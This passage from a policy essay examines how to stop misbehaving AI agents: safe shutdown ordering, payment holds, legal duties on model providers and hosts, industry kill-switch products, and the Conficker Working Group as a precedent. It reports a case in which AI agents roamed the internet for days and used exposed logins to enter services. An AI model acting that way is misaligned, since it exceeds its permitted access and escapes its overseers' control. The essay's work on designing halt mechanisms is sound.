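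Databases handle this better because they can group several changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. If the assistant is moving 10,000 customer records to a new table in one transaction and stops after 6,000, the database discards the partial move. If it is moving them one at a time, the same stop leaves 6,000 records in the new table and 4,000 in the old one, and the client's website may not work with either.

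| When the stop arrives | How to reach a safe state | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Before the payment request leaves | Discard the request | Scaffold |
| After it leaves, but before a reply | Mark it unknown and check the reference | Scaffold or operator, with the payment company |
| After the payment company has scheduled it | Hold or cancel it | Payment company |
| After the money has arrived | Record it, and seek a refund if it was wrong | Operator, with the recipient or payment company |
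| During a database transaction | Undo the whole change | Database |
| During separate database changes | Finish or reverse them from a saved list | Operator |

The order of the shutdown steps matters because revoking the assistant's database login first could prevent it from reversing a partial change, and deleting the server could destroy the list of what it had done. In most cases it would be better to block new tool calls, give the current action perhaps 30 seconds to finish, copy the log elsewhere and then revoke the credentials. But if a script is forwarding a client's mail, the programmer should revoke the mailbox token immediately and fix any resulting problems afterwards.

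Perez also proposes slowing some actions so there is time to stop them. A bank could hold a transfer before settlement, a storage service could keep deleted files recoverable, and a mail service could delay a message. A one-day hold on first payments to new recipients would give the programmer a day to cancel the $900 transfer. It would also delay legitimate payments, so he would limit such holds to actions that could do enough harm to justify the wait, with exceptions where waiting is dangerous.

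### Placing the duty on model providers alone

Model providers are the easiest companies to regulate. The largest are few and well known, they have staff on duty at all hours, and one of them can cut off thousands of agents at once. Courts have placed duties on a central company before. Perez cites a 2014 ruling in which the EU's highest court required Google to remove certain links from searches for a person's name, so the person did not have to pursue every website separately. But the ruling also left Google to weigh privacy against the public's right to information, and a duty to stop agents would likewise leave many difficult decisions to model providers.

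*AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) bases its case on incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents roamed the internet for four days. It reports that the agents used exposed logins to enter at least four publicly available services. This supports sharing the duty more widely, because the owners of those services could have revoked the logins without waiting for OpenAI.

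*An AI 'Kill Switch'*, a post by the campaign group ControlAI, argues that governments should be able to stop several companies' systems at once, since reaching the right people at another company could take hours or days. This would help if an agent kept switching between providers. However, a single switch would attract attackers, and one mistaken order could interrupt services that depend on any of those providers. A tested emergency contact at each company would avoid most of that delay with much less risk.

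The case against relying on model providers alone is that they cannot stop the scaffold, work already queued elsewhere, or a model on the operator's own computer. Relying only on providers spares small firms the cost of new duties, but it leaves out small hosts and payment companies that could stop things a model provider cannot.

### Perez's duty at every site

Perez would require whoever controls each place where an agent can be halted to keep the ability to stop it, and to use that ability when ordered. In an emergency, the supervising agency could also send orders to infrastructure firms, but only to avert serious and imminent harm. These firms include companies that supply computing power, host models or run the gateways that carry agents' requests to their tools.

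Each order would identify the activity to stop, give reasons and limit disruption to other users. It would also state the conditions for resuming the activity and who could certify that they had been met. The order would expire after a short period unless the agency made a fresh case for renewing it, and anyone affected could seek a prompt review. Before deployment, every party whose cooperation a stop requires would also have to be bound by a shared plan for carrying it out.

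This proposal fits how people assemble agents like the programmer's, because it covers her server host and payment company as well as Anthropic. It would also set in advance who acts first, which matters when one company's action could destroy records that another needs.

Round-the-clock staffing could be a considerable burden on small firms, since keeping one person on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time jobs. A hosting company with ten employees could not easily afford that, though it could probably monitor an emergency phone number and suspend a server within a few hours. The law could set longer deadlines for small firms and reserve the shortest for companies whose services could do serious harm within minutes.

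The shared plan is also impractical if each operator has to negotiate it. The programmer cannot persuade her mail company to sign a special agreement for one assistant. Each service could instead publish standard terms explaining how to suspend an agent's connection and how long this takes. OpenClaw could then compile a one-page plan from the accounts she has connected.

A more serious objection is that the duty could lead to surveillance. Perez's duty would require a host to be able to stop an agent and to obey orders, but not to search for dangerous agents. A host that feared punishment for acting too slowly might still start inspecting its customers' files and traffic. The law should therefore state that hosts have no general duty to monitor. Perez also cites a precedent for this, a 2011 file-sharing case in which the EU's highest court ruled that judges could not make an internet provider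 filter all its customers' traffic at its own expense. A host should have to act on a specific, well-founded notice about one server, but should face no penalty for failing to discover the agent on its own.

### Standards and contracts

Companies can make some of these arrangements without a new law. MuleSoft, owned by the software company Salesforce, has developed a product called Agent Kill Switch. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), it can halt a single request, session or agent, or a company's whole account, and then block the credentials the agent needs. A company could require its suppliers to support such a product and specify in their contracts how quickly each supplier must act.

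Government can encourage this without requiring it. McEachran describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in September 2026 that would have NIST develop standards and best practices for controlling agents. Standards can change faster than laws, and a company can adopt them in every country where it operates.

But companies choose which promises to make. In September 2026, President Trump and executives of six large technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Perez notes that it recommends controls and audits but does not mention halting a system. He also found that none of the safety frameworks from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provides for stopping a model already running. Contracts also don't cover criminals, who will not sign them.

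### The Conficker Working Group

The best-documented test of voluntary cooperation was Conficker, a self-spreading Windows program that began infecting computers in November 2008. Microsoft had released a fix in October, but the program still reached millions of computers. Each infected machine generated a list of 250 internet addresses every day and tried to contact them for instructions. The program's author could generate the same list and take control by registering just one address.

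Researchers worked out how to predict the lists, so they could register or block the addresses first. At first, a small company called Support Intelligence did much of this at its own expense. In February 2009, Microsoft announced a wider effort with antivirus companies, academics, the registries that manage internet addresses, and the address system's coordinator, ICANN, though no law required them to take part.

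The author responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day across more than 100 registries. The group had less than three weeks to prepare. Even blocking 99.9% of the addresses would have left 50 open each day.

The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the Department of Homeland Security, found that nearly everyone interviewed credited the working group with keeping the worm's author from controlling the infected machines. The interviewees were members of the working group, but its collaboration was remarkable for competitors with no formal structure. In March 2009 the group missed two or three addresses, which let the worm's author update some machines, and nearly a million moved to the newer version.

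The group could not clean the infected computers, and at least five million were still infected when the Rendon Group did its research. The program accepted only updates with the right digital signature, so defenders could not send it a command to delete itself. One expert also complained that a Canadian law against running software on other people's computers without permission kept defenders from distributing a cure. Cutting off an agent's model has a similar limit, because the scaffold stays on the operator's machine.

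Voluntary cooperation was also hard to sustain. Members worked unpaid at nights and weekends, and several described burnout. Some worried that antitrust law might apply to competitors working together. One member explained that nobody could give orders because people would quit. Some national registries refused to block addresses without a court order (Piscitello, 2010, *Conficker Summary and Review*). The lists of addresses changed every day, so a one-day delay could let the worm's author reach infected computers.

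A similar group for AI agents would find it harder to know where to act. Conficker's defenders knew which addresses the infected machines would try next and which registry controlled each one. An agent can use any of thousands of services, and outsiders may not know which accounts it holds. The companies involved would need to share evidence, such as the text of a forged email or the address of a server, before they could act together.

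Piscitello, who worked for ICANN, concluded that future responses would need both formal arrangements and volunteers. ICANN later created a fast procedure that lets registries facing a security threat ask to be excused temporarily from parts of their contracts, even for emergency action they have already taken. Lawmakers could give mail companies, hosts and model providers similar protection when they share evidence or suspend accounts in good faith during a serious incident. They could also fund an up-to-date contact list and the two to five permanent staff that the people who fought Conficker wished they had had. Some companies would still refuse to help, and the authorities would need a stop order for them.
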